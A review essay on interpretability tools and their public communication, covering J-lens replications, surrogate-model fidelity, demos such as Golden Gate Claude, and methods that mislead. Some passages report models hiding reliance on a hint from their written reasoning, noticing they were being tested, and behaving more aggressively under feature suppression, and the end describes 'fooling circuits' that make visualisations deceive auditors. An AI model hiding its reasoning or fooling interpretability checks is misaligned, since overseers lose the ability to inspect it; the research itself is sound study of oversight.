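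The same page gives a way to judge such numbers. Two lenses for the same version of Olmo, fitted on different sets of 25 texts, had a similarity of 0.987, so the choice of texts makes only a small difference. The author also warns against comparing lenses by raw similarity when studying training, because much of the Jacobian reflects information that passes through the layers unchanged. As a result, a model with random weights scored 0.509 against the fully trained one. Subtracting that part lowered the score to 0.008.

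### Replications on open-weight models

Anthropic sent Nanda an advance draft, so he could include a replication in his review. He worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two junior researchers he was supervising. They fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 texts and wrote new test questions suited to that model's abilities.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
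| Holding a concept in mind while writing something else | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts behind prompts in other languages | Replicated |
| Finding the correct spelling behind a typing error | Replicated |
| Finding a concept that a passage evokes but does not name | Low scores, but related words ranked high; Nanda counts it as a success |
| Swapping the unstated step in a factual question | Worked, but swapping the answer itself worked better |
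| Planning a rhyme in advance | Failed |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated, but the results in the table are more mixed. The result for factual questions is important because, on Claude, swapping the unstated step had worked better in the middle layers, which was a main reason to think that the model was reasoning in steps. Nanda attributes the different result on Qwen to the questions being too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose internal patterns are closely related. He attributes the two failures to possible mistakes by his group or to a weaker model. These explanations are all plausible, but nobody has yet shown which are right.

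The group also made a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including several that mean "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the lens on puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, where the model had to work out what kind of text it was reading. When the researchers suppressed them, the model was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. They call the result preliminary because they tested only two hand-picked prompts of each kind.

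*JLence* covers four smaller models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. It reports that five of six main findings reproduced. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens showed "Paris" many layers before the logit lens did in all four models. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together.

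The sixth finding did not reproduce. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" had left Claude writing fluent Spanish, but on the small models it also turned the continuation into French. At least one other person reported the same result. The France swap was also less precise than it looked. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, it also changed the capital of Germany to Beijing, so the edit seems to have acted on something like "European country" rather than "France".

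A further test compared removing the lens patterns altogether with removing a random part of the same size. On Gemma, performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6% without the lens patterns and by 31.8% without the random part. These drops are too close to show that reasoning depends on the J-space in particular. *JLence* suggests that the separation appears only in much larger models, but it also used a simpler method than Anthropic to pick out the J-space, and either could explain why their results differ.

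The hosted demo also had problems with smaller models. Neuronpedia warned users that swaps on these models could easily have too strong an effect, and advised applying them to fewer layers.

#### False positives

Nanda expects the lens to give many false positives, because the method is wrong or people misread its results. He would use the lens to suggest explanations for odd behaviour and then look for other evidence. He also asked for more data on how often it is right.

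Another researcher used a ready-made lens from Neuronpedia to run a test on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, without having to fit a lens first. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Sometimes it followed the hint and sometimes it worked out the right answer. The researcher kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning did not mention the hint, then tried to tell from the lens which answers had relied on the hint. On 282 new examples, the lens did no better than counting words in the model's written text. The test covers one small model and one kind of hidden behaviour, but someone would want this sort of test before using the lens to flag such behaviour.

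### The GPT-2 result

The clearest negative result came from a self-described beginner who is neither an AI researcher nor a developer and used AI to write the code. The beginner compared the J-lens with the older logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The J-lens did worse on all 11 layers tested in the small version and on 22 of 23 in the medium one. On the remaining layer, it ranked the correct token one place higher than the logit lens did, but both ranked it around 220th.

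The implementation seems to have been sound. It gave exactly the same results as the logit lens when an identity matrix replaced the Jacobian. The author checked it against Anthropic's code and also found that refitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

However, the main score measured how highly each lens ranked the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens poor at this, so this part of the GPT-2 result agrees with their paper. The beginner's second test is harder to dismiss because the J-lens also lost at predicting the following five tokens, which is closer to what it should be good at. Neither test covered unspoken intermediate steps, where the J-lens did best on Claude.

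The choice of model also matters. The two versions of GPT-2 have 124 million and 355 million parameters, so they are tiny by current standards and may do little step-by-step reasoning. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that it fails entirely on some other model families, such as BLOOM and OPT.

Model size seems to be part of the explanation. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the J-lens did better in a model with 7 billion. At one layer of the larger model, the J-lens's top word was the model's own next token 11% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens. The GPT-2 result is best read as a limit on where the J-lens is useful, and it provides little evidence about whether larger models have a workspace.

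The beginner also caught a false success. After setting most of the Jacobian's smaller entries to zero, the J-lens appeared to win on 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 test prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. These are common in any text, so a lens that always predicts them can score well without reading anything from the model. Others who score lenses by rank can now check for this.

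### Corrections and new uses

Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether the noise in the early layers was a failure of the lens. An outside group has since produced good evidence that it was.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a small change to the backward pass. The usual calculation differentiates through every nonlinear step in the model, and its errors build up as it goes back through the layers. The R-lens treats some of those steps as fixed, which keeps the errors smaller with almost no extra computation. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi comes from, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14.

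A word that appears so early might be just an association with "sushi" that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed the pattern for the intermediate concept on 30 questions and measured how much accuracy fell. On nearly all the models, it fell more when they removed the R-lens pattern than when they removed the J-lens one. The exceptions were two smaller models, when the researchers changed only the first half of the layers. The R-lens was also no better at reading concepts on the smallest models, but its lead grew with model size, up to a DeepSeek model with 284 billion parameters.

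*U-Space* credits this correction, the R-lens, to Blank and her colleagues. They already knew the method well, and Blank had worked on Nanda's replication. They published matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models as *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, so others can compare the two without fitting either.

Other groups have studied why the lens works. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours what they call coherent features, which are directions in which a small change grows as it passes through the layers and has a similar effect at different positions in the text. When they changed small models' tasks to make a feature more or less coherent, the lens responded as their theory predicted. The theory explains some of Anthropic's results without assuming a global workspace, though they take no position on whether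 one exists. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) treats the lens as an estimate of the outputs the model is anticipating, works out when the estimate goes wrong and proposes an improved version.

Some researchers now use the lens to study other questions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fits a lens for Qwen3-8B on 24 texts, then counts how many of the top ten words at each point are on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words for falsehood. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to models that pass their state through the same layers several times, a design that Anthropic's paper did not cover.

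### Shared work between organisations

Most of these studies came from individuals or single groups who downloaded what they needed. The attribution graph tools led to a more organised effort. In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research published a joint post, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. Lin, whose organisation took part, reports that four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven designs of transcoder, the component that makes the graphs readable. He thought a single team would have found this burdensome and taken longer.

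The groups released more tools with the post, including a new, more memory-efficient version of *circuit-tracer*, cross-layer transcoders for two small models, and EleutherAI's software for training transcoders on modest hardware. Researchers from three of the organisations also made a two-part video course on reading the graphs.

Publishing the code was only part of what made this possible. Lin says Anthropic also spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. Anthropic does not promise such help for every tool. Its *headvis*, which displays the parts of a model that move information between tokens, comes with a notice that nobody maintains it and the company will not accept contributions. The J-lens code has a similar notice. Outsiders can still correct such a tool, as the R-lens shows, but their corrections end up in separate places,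 so a new user has to know where to look.

### How much people reuse these tools

Reuse is hard to measure. Hugging Face does not track downloads of Neuronpedia's ready-made lenses (*jacobian-lens*) or of the Olmo lenses, according to their pages. Anthropic's code had 811 stars six days after it appeared on GitHub, according to SourcePulse's page *jacobian-lens by anthropics*. A star takes one click, and many people use stars as bookmarks, so the count measures interest in the week of a well-publicised launch rather than reuse.

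Other figures come closer to measuring use. Neuronpedia's early count of attribution graphs was about 5,000, but a few enthusiasts could have made many of them, and the count includes graphs made out of curiosity as well as those made for studies. In July 2026 Neuronpedia also reported a surge of contributions to SAELens, a code library for training and using SAEs, and thanked four contributors by name, which gives some idea of the scale.

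Papers are better evidence, because their authors have to say what they did with the tool. Within about four months of the release, at least six papers had studied the J-lens or used it in their experiments, and Barez and colleagues gave it its own section in their survey. That is quick for a new method, but it doesn't show that the method is right, since researchers can use a lens without testing it. These counts also leave out people who tried a tool, got nothing useful and didn't write about it. The GPT-2 experiment could easily have gone unreported in the same way.

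### Claims about closed models

All the replications above used open-weight models, while the main results are about Claude. An outsider who gets a different result therefore has to work out whether the original finding was wrong or the models differ.

An attempt to reproduce one of Anthropic's earlier results shows how hard this can be to settle. Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. To pass, the model had to say that it did, name the concept, do both before its own text could reveal the answer, and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

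An independent researcher repeated this on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, and got no passes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The model wrote normally but did not mention the concept when the injected pattern was weak, and named the concept but wrote nonsense when it was strong. No strength in between got the model to name the concept while writing normally.

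The researcher tentatively concludes that the ability comes from how Anthropic trains Claude. But the experiment used a compressed version of Llama to save money, tested only two concepts and used different injection software, and any of these might have caused the failure. The result is still evidence against the broad claim that any large, fully trained chatbot can do this. Other groups have found weaker signs of the ability in open-weight models, such as a model that detected something odd but couldn't name the concept.

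A small natural language autoencoder raises the same problem. Andy Xu trained one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found that its descriptions worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but could not reproduce more complex findings, such as a model planning a rhyme. The tool may have missed the plan, or a model this small may not make one.

A success on Qwen also can't confirm every result in Anthropic's paper. If the J-lens works there, that supports the general claim in the paper's title, which is about language models and not just Claude. But only someone with access to Claude's activations can check the success rates Anthropic reported for swaps on Claude, or its finding that Claude privately noticed it was being tested.

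#### How well one model stands in for another

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measures how far results from an open model carry over to a closed one. It compares eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

Their main test used yes-or-no questions about a passage. For each question they calculated how strongly a model preferred one answer:

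*ℓ* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

They then removed one sentence of the prompt and calculated the preference again. The change shows how much the model had relied on that sentence:

Δ*ℓ* = *ℓ*(full prompt) − *ℓ*(sentence removed)

If *ℓ* falls from 2.0 to 0.5, for example, the sentence contributed 1.5 towards "yes". The researchers did this for more than 27,000 pieces of text. They scored each pair of models from 0 to 1 by *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other model's numbers can predict.

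Between open and closed models, the median score was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the effect of removing a sentence. So two models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text. The closest match was between two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, at 0.83, which suggests that a good stand-in has to be a closely related model.

The open models had very similar attention patterns, with a median score of 0.90. But these patterns were almost no guide to which sentences affected the answer, with a median below 0.01. A research group could therefore find the same attention pattern in two models and wrongly conclude that the models reason in the same way.

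The study covered only tasks with a fixed set of answers, and it did not test the J-lens or attribution graphs. The gap between the two scores also narrowed, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers separated the questions by their correct answer. Still, the study is one of the few to directly measure something that most interpretability research on open models assumes.

The researchers had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because users cannot get the probabilities the method needs from those models. Outsiders therefore cannot use even this fairly simple test to check how well Qwen stands in for Claude. Better access would help, but so far readers have to rely on Anthropic for results on its own models.

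### Shared mistakes and easy questions

When everyone uses the same tool, they can all make the same mistake. The Olmo author's final check was that the new code matched a published lens. This caught four errors, but matching would also have reproduced any error in the published lens. An independent implementation such as *JLence* gives better protection, because its tests compare the lens with the model's actual behaviour. Reimplementing a tool therefore has some value even when its code has been released.

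Conventions can spread in the same way. *U-Space* reads every model at two-thirds of its depth because Gurnee and colleagues had found that the J-lens works best after the first third and before the last layers. Fixing the layer in advance is good practice, since it stops researchers from searching for the layer with the best result. But the finding behind this choice may not hold for every model, and the R-lens has already shown that some of the early layers contain more than people thought.

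Free tools may also affect what people choose to study. Ostrow and colleagues showed that the J-lens finds some kinds of feature more easily than others, and it misses concepts that have no single word. If many groups start with it because it takes one night on a laptop, they will learn most about the features it finds easily. Chlenski and colleagues describe a similar split in the choice of model, with company researchers studying their own systems and academic groups studying small open ones in the hope that the findings carry over. Qwen models appear in most of the replications described here, partly because ready-made lenses exist for them.

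It is hard to say how much this distorts the field, because nobody knows what these researchers would have done without the tools. Some, including the beginner who tested GPT-2, might not have done any interpretability research.

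## What the public gains from demos, articles and videos

Most people who come across an interpretability release will never run its code. They may read the plain-language post, try the demo for a few minutes or watch a video. From these they could gain:

- a correct idea of how models work, such as knowing that a language model produces text one token at a time
- a sense of what researchers do not know, such as how much of a model's activity a display leaves out
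- the ability to question a company's claims about its own model.

Researchers have measured whether people gain a correct idea of how models work, mostly with short quizzes. But they tested tools that teach the basic design of a neural network, so the results may not carry over to demos of interpretability findings. For the other two gains, there seem to be only anecdotes.

### Interactive articles and teaching tools

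*Communicating with Interactive Articles* (Hohman, Conlen and colleagues, 2020) reviews research from education, journalism and data visualisation, along with more than 60 existing articles. It lists five things interactive articles can do: connect people with data, make a system playful, prompt readers to reflect, personalise the reading, and reduce mental effort. Some of the techniques have good support. For example, quizzes help people remember what they have read, and learners do better when they explain the material to themselves, though an ordinary textbook can use both techniques too.

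Fred Hohman told the journalism site Storybench that interactive techniques give "a moderate boost in information retention". According to the review, however, few studies have tested whether interactive articles work, large publishers do not share their data, and laboratory results may not match how people read at home. One of the few available figures came from the *New York Times*, which said that only a fraction of its readers interact with anything beyond the static content. Conlen's thesis, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, also notes a lack of evidence about real use. Many readers are likely to miss a group's main point if it appears only after they move a slider.

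*CNN Explainer* (2020) describes a website that shows how a convolutional neural network, a common design for recognising images, classifies a picture. Its makers watched 16 students use it in sessions of about 50 minutes. The students' average ratings were above 6 out of 7 on every question except how easy the tool was to understand. The study shows that the students liked the tool, but it had no comparison group and didn't test how much they learned.

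The students rated the animations highest. But those who watched an animation of the network scanning an image did not report understanding the operation until they had also read the notes or looked at the formula. The makers cite earlier research that similarly found that animating an algorithm does not automatically improve learning, although it may help by leading learners to predict what will happen next.

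#### A randomised comparison

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides the best controlled evidence. It presents a website that explains the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The site runs GPT-2 in the visitor's browser and draws the path from the prompt, through the layers, to the probabilities of the next token. Visitors can type their own text and change settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens. More than 490,000 people have used the site.

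The researchers recruited people online who wanted to learn about generative AI but said they knew little about it. They randomly assigned each person to the website, an illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or videos on transformers from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. They had cut irrelevant material from the blog post and the videos. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions. The final sample was 90 people, with 30 in each group.

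The table compares the website with the other two. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the materials were equally good.

| Measure | Website against blog post | Website against videos |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | Higher (*p* = 0.021) | Higher (*p* = 0.021) |
| Participants' own rating of their understanding | Higher (*p* = 0.006) | About the same |
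| Rating of the learning experience | Higher (*p* = 0.026) | Higher (*p* = 0.033) |
| Mental effort | Lower (*p* = 0.044) | About the same |

Website users answered 73.3% of the quiz questions correctly on average, or about five out of seven. Video viewers did no better than blog post readers, although they rated their own understanding about as highly as website users did. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can give an "illusory understanding", which feels clear at the time but leaves little that people can recall. One viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5 but admitted to not remembering the details in the quiz. However, video viewers were less confident than website users about explaining the basics to someone else (*p* = 0.047), so some of them seem to have noticed the gap in their knowledge.

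The website did well on topics where visitors could try something interactively, such as how the model chooses among possible next tokens. Scores were lower on the MLP, the only topic with no interactive part of its own. This suggests that interaction helps, though the MLP may be harder to understand anyway.

These results call for caution for several reasons. The people who built the website also ran the study, and two of the three instructors who chose the quiz topics were among its authors. The researchers used one-sided statistical tests, which could detect only an advantage for the website. They excluded 38 of the 128 people who started, mainly to remove inattentive participants, but many real visitors to a demo do not pay much attention either. The quiz came straight after the session, so the study did not measure what participants remembered a week later.

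Some misunderstandings also remained. Cho and colleagues wanted visitors to see what temperature really does, because people often describe it as a "creativity" control. One participant who praised the website still wrote about setting "how much creativity I want it to have".

The study covers how a transformer works. Visitors need this background before a grid of words arranged by layer and token makes much sense. Cho and colleagues describe Anthropic's interactive papers and circuit-tracing tools as made for experts, and say their own website is meant to supply the background. A group that wants the public to use its demo could link to a website like theirs.

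### Video audiences and costs

The 3Blue1Brown series on transformers had more than 7.5 million views when Cho and colleagues used it, about 15 times the number of people who had visited their website. Views and users are different measures, since someone who watches three parts of a series adds three views. A popular video could still teach more people than a website that teaches each visitor better, but it could also leave more people with a false sense of understanding. View counts do not distinguish between these outcomes. The argument about research debt is also based on the number of readers, without a test of what they learn.

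Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to estimate what a donor's money buys. Marcus Abramovitch helps to choose grants for Manifund, a funding platform that has paid for AI safety videos, so he is not a disinterested observer. He calculated:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

He then divided the result by the cost of the videos, including the value of unpaid work and minus any advertising income. *Qa* is the importance of the audience, *Qf* is the importance of the message and how well the video conveys it, and *Qm* is how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. When creators did not supply data, he usually assumed that people watched 33% of each video.

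Abramovitch estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Mox, which was recruiting for a paid fellowship for video creators, gives a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. The two figures may not be independent, since the introduction to Abramovitch's article mentions a possible fellowship at Mox.

| What the money pays for | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Adjusted for quality? |
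|---|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels (Abramovitch) | 150–300 | Yes |
| AI safety videos in general (Mox) | About 120 | Not stated |
| Robert Miles's channel, calculated from Abramovitch's inputs | About 32 | No |
| Promoting an existing YouTube video | About 8 | No |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | About 8 | No |

The advertising figures leave out the cost of making the video. Robert Miles's channel has about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for roughly $1 million, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar, which is about four times what advertising buys. Most of the rest of the channel's apparent advantage comes from the quality factors. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a factor of 12 because a few people told him that Miles's videos had helped lead them into AI safety careers. That factor alone would raise the channel's figure from 32 to about 380. Someone who chose a factor of 3 would get a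 very different ranking from the same viewing data.

The viewing and cost data are uncertain too. Abramovitch used public grants to estimate that Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated films, had spent about $3.5 million, but the channel told him the figure was $4,395,132. The channel had the most views in the comparison but ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness. Another creator replied that his short videos got 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not the 18 Abramovitch had listed. He also reported that viewers of his most popular podcasts watched about 12% of them, well below the assumed 33%.

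None of these figures measures learning. In a comment on the estimate, the film-maker Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs or behaviour. He also thought the article should have asked about cost per view. A longer reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

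Most of this evidence is about AI safety channels in general. There seem to be no comparable estimates for Welch Labs, an independent channel that has explained SAEs, or for the short films that laboratories release with their papers. The laboratories could publish the viewing data for their films, as some of these creators did, but they would need a quiz or a follow-up survey to find out what viewers learned.

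### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's best-known public demonstration of interpretability was Golden Gate Claude. On 21 May 2024 the company published a paper on millions of features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Two days later Anthropic turned this feature up and let anyone talk to the altered model on its website for 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the goal was "to let people see the impact our interpretability work can have".

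The effect was easy to see. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Simon Willison, a technology blogger, saved a recipe for a chocolate-covered Golden Gate Bridge. He also recorded the page's notice, which described the model as experimental and told users not to expect "reasonable" responses.

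A visitor to the Golden Gate Claude demo could learn that developers can change a model's behaviour by changing something inside it, and that the effect can be quite specific. The model still wrote recipes and stories, but it kept mentioning the bridge in them. Anyone who asked ordinary Claude the same question could see the difference.

Visitors had to trust Anthropic's account of how it had changed the model. A hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge could have produced many of the same replies. Anthropic said it had used neither an instruction nor extra training, but visitors could not inspect the model to check. A hobbyist, liamobuilds, tried similar steering on a different model in *Changing How an AI Thinks, From the Inside*, using an SAE that Google had already trained and released.

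The demo also could not show how typical the feature was, because Anthropic had millions to choose from and had reason to pick one that worked clearly. Turning a feature up far beyond its usual strength reveals little about what it does in an ordinary conversation.

A visitor also could not conclude that the method makes models safer. Anthropic wrote that it could use the same techniques on features related to dangerous code, crime or deception, and that with further research this could help with safety. A later test shows why turning down an alarming feature may not help. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the model behaved more aggressively. It had apparently been using those features to recognise and avoid unsafe actions.

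Some people concluded more than the demo could support. liamobuilds wrote that the change had shifted Claude's "worldview" and that the model began to think it was the bridge. Anthropic made this easy to believe by announcing that the model would say it "imagines" it looks like the bridge. A model's description of itself is weak evidence for such claims, and in one conversation that a user posted online, the altered model denied any obsession with the bridge.

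UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) describes another experiment with the altered model's replies. The author presented them to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked for a diagnosis. Opus listed confabulation, repeated returns to the same subject and a lack of insight. This is an entertaining use of the demo, but the author had already told Opus that the speaker had dementia. A test of the altered model would at least need to present ordinary Claude's replies in the same way and compare the diagnoses.

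### Browsing the Neuron Persona Library

The Neuron Persona Library, a website from October 2026, offers a whole collection of results instead of a few examples. It presents an experiment that pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI.

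Anthropic's *Assistant axis* gives some background to these replies. A language model first learns from text to simulate many kinds of character. Later training selects one of them, the helpful Assistant that users normally talk to. Disturbing the model may sometimes bring out another character.

Visitors can search and filter the replies, or look up any neuron by its layer and number. A map shows every neuron as a dot, coloured by the type of reply. The site also compares several models that went through the same procedure. These features let visitors check whether a striking reply is typical, which was hard to do with Golden Gate Claude.

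The searchable list can still easily give the wrong impression. It contains all the persona replies, 35,074 off-topic replies, and 8,827 replies in which the assistant had changed and the weirdness score was at least 6, together about 9% of the total. The other 91%, including the normal replies, can be found only by looking up individual neurons. Someone scrolling through the list will therefore see mostly strange behaviour, even though most pushes did not produce it, so the percentages need to be as easy to find as the replies.

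Visitors also need to know what counts as normal for each model. One model, talkie, usually answers as a person of its time, so the site counts a reply in the voice of an ordinary person as normal for talkie but as a persona for the other models.

A strange reply also does not prove that the neuron stands for a particular character. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas that uses SAE features, shows why a comparison with random directions is useful. At one layer, 108 feature directions passed the researchers' first filter, but so did 36 random directions. The researchers classed 69% of the random directions as indistinct, compared with 26% of the real ones. The real features had more specific effects, but a visitor who saw only one result could not have known whether a random direction would have produced the same reply.

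Single neurons are probably even harder to interpret than features. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a blog post with results its author calls highly experimental, reports that the activations of individual neurons in a small Gemma model are usually uninformative. Neuronpedia began as a game in which visitors guessed what a neuron did from the texts that activated it most. One early critic pointed out that two neurons can respond to similar texts but have different functions in the network.

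The library also needs its content warning that some replies are sexual, hateful, violent or about self-harm, and that they are "not anyone's view". Nobody can choose 884,736 replies by hand, so some will be material that the library's makers would have left out of a prepared demo. A teacher might prefer a smaller set that someone has read through.

### Learning to question claims

A few visitors have become more critical after using a tool. One student in the *CNN Explainer* study looked for images that might confuse the network and found a pizza topped with bell pepper. The network gave a probability of 0.71 to bell pepper and 0.2 to ladybird. The student decided that the model was "not robust" and suggested that a red dot had misled it. Another student uploaded a photograph of himself, which the network classified as espresso, and began tracing back through the layers to find out why.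 Both could do this because the website let them use their own pictures.

Discussing a demo with other people can also correct a misinterpretation that someone trying it alone might have kept. In the LessWrong post *Banana in Bostrom out paperclip maximization is one token*, a visitor to a J-space demo removed a single direction from a Qwen model and got a very different continuation of a text about AI. The visitor treated this as a sign of misalignment, meaning that the model had goals its developers did not intend. A commenter replied that the model seemed to be writing science fiction, and that writing a story about a frightening AI does not make a model misaligned. The visitor said this made sense and admitted using "misalignment" too loosely.

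Most people will rely on a writer to question the research for them. The guide to interpretability methods in Astral Codex Ten explains several techniques to general readers and discusses why each falls short. For example, Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern linked to Claude Mythos Preview's suspicion that it was being tested, to find out how the model would behave without that suspicion. Some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly. The guide points out that the suppression might have removed 1% of the suspicion or all of it, and that Anthropic did not report whether the suppression had made the model less capable. Anthropic's published account gave the writer enough detail to raise these objections.

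Nobody seems to have tested how many readers learn to ask such questions themselves. Researchers could find out with an experiment like the one Cho and colleagues ran. After people had used a demo like Golden Gate Claude, the researchers could quiz them on which claims the demo supports: that the company can change the model's behaviour, that it understands most of what the model does, or that it can make the model safe. They could also ask what else people would need to see before believing each claim.

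## Why a convincing display can mislead

A display can mislead because it misrepresents what the model computes, or because viewers conclude more from it than it shows. Better methods can reduce the first kind of error. The second can occur even with an accurate display and depends more on how people use the tool.

### Displays that do not match the model

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

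*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmons" to describe interpretability methods that return an explanation when there is nothing relevant to explain. One example uses BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. Even so, a simple classifier could use its activations to predict, with some success, whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. A random network's activations still contain information about the input words, which may have been enough for the classifier to work.

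In several of the experiments below, researchers apply a method where it should find little or nothing and check whether the result still looks convincing.

#### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer.

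The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network was randomised, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of it was random. With integrated gradients, another popular method, the map for a photograph of a junco still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the numbers behind the map had changed almost at once, including which pixels counted for the decision and which counted against it. Someone comparing the maps from before and after by eye could easily have missed this.

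The researchers also trained models on shuffled labels, so that the models could only memorise the answers. These models scored over 95% on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the model had learned to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a trained model. The outline of a bird is in the photograph, so a map that traces it looks sensible whatever the model has learned.

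Later work narrowed the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients do respond to randomisation, and that the result depends on how researchers randomise the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the choice of images matters too. It tested Guided Backpropagation on purpose-made images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. The method highlighted the right object and passed the test. A picture of a single object may therefore be a poor test, because a trained model and a random one can both appear to focus on it.

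#### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the kind of evidence a feature dashboard shows. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron.

The sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who had used only one of these collections could have given the neuron a clear but wrong label.

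To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or a random selection. Some of the top-activating sets came from neurons and others from random directions in BERT's activations.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
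|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest match to a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were real, since the annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in the randomly chosen sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a neuron is not evidence that the model uses that neuron for a concept. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

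Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. They found some directions along which a particular word became steadily more or less common, so the method can find a consistent meaning. They recommend checking any label on several collections.

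#### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation starts with random noise and adjusts it until the resulting picture strongly activates a chosen part of an image model. The journal *Distill* published influential work using this method. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who can alter the model can make these pictures show almost anything.

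The researchers' first technique used a small "fooling circuit" of six units. One unit distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passed on the signal of a unit that responded to feathers when the input was a photograph, and of one that responded to doughnuts when it was a visualisation. Anyone who visualised the final unit would therefore see a doughnut, even though it did not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa.

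A second technique gave all 512 units in a layer of another model nearly identical pictures, without changing the model's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible.

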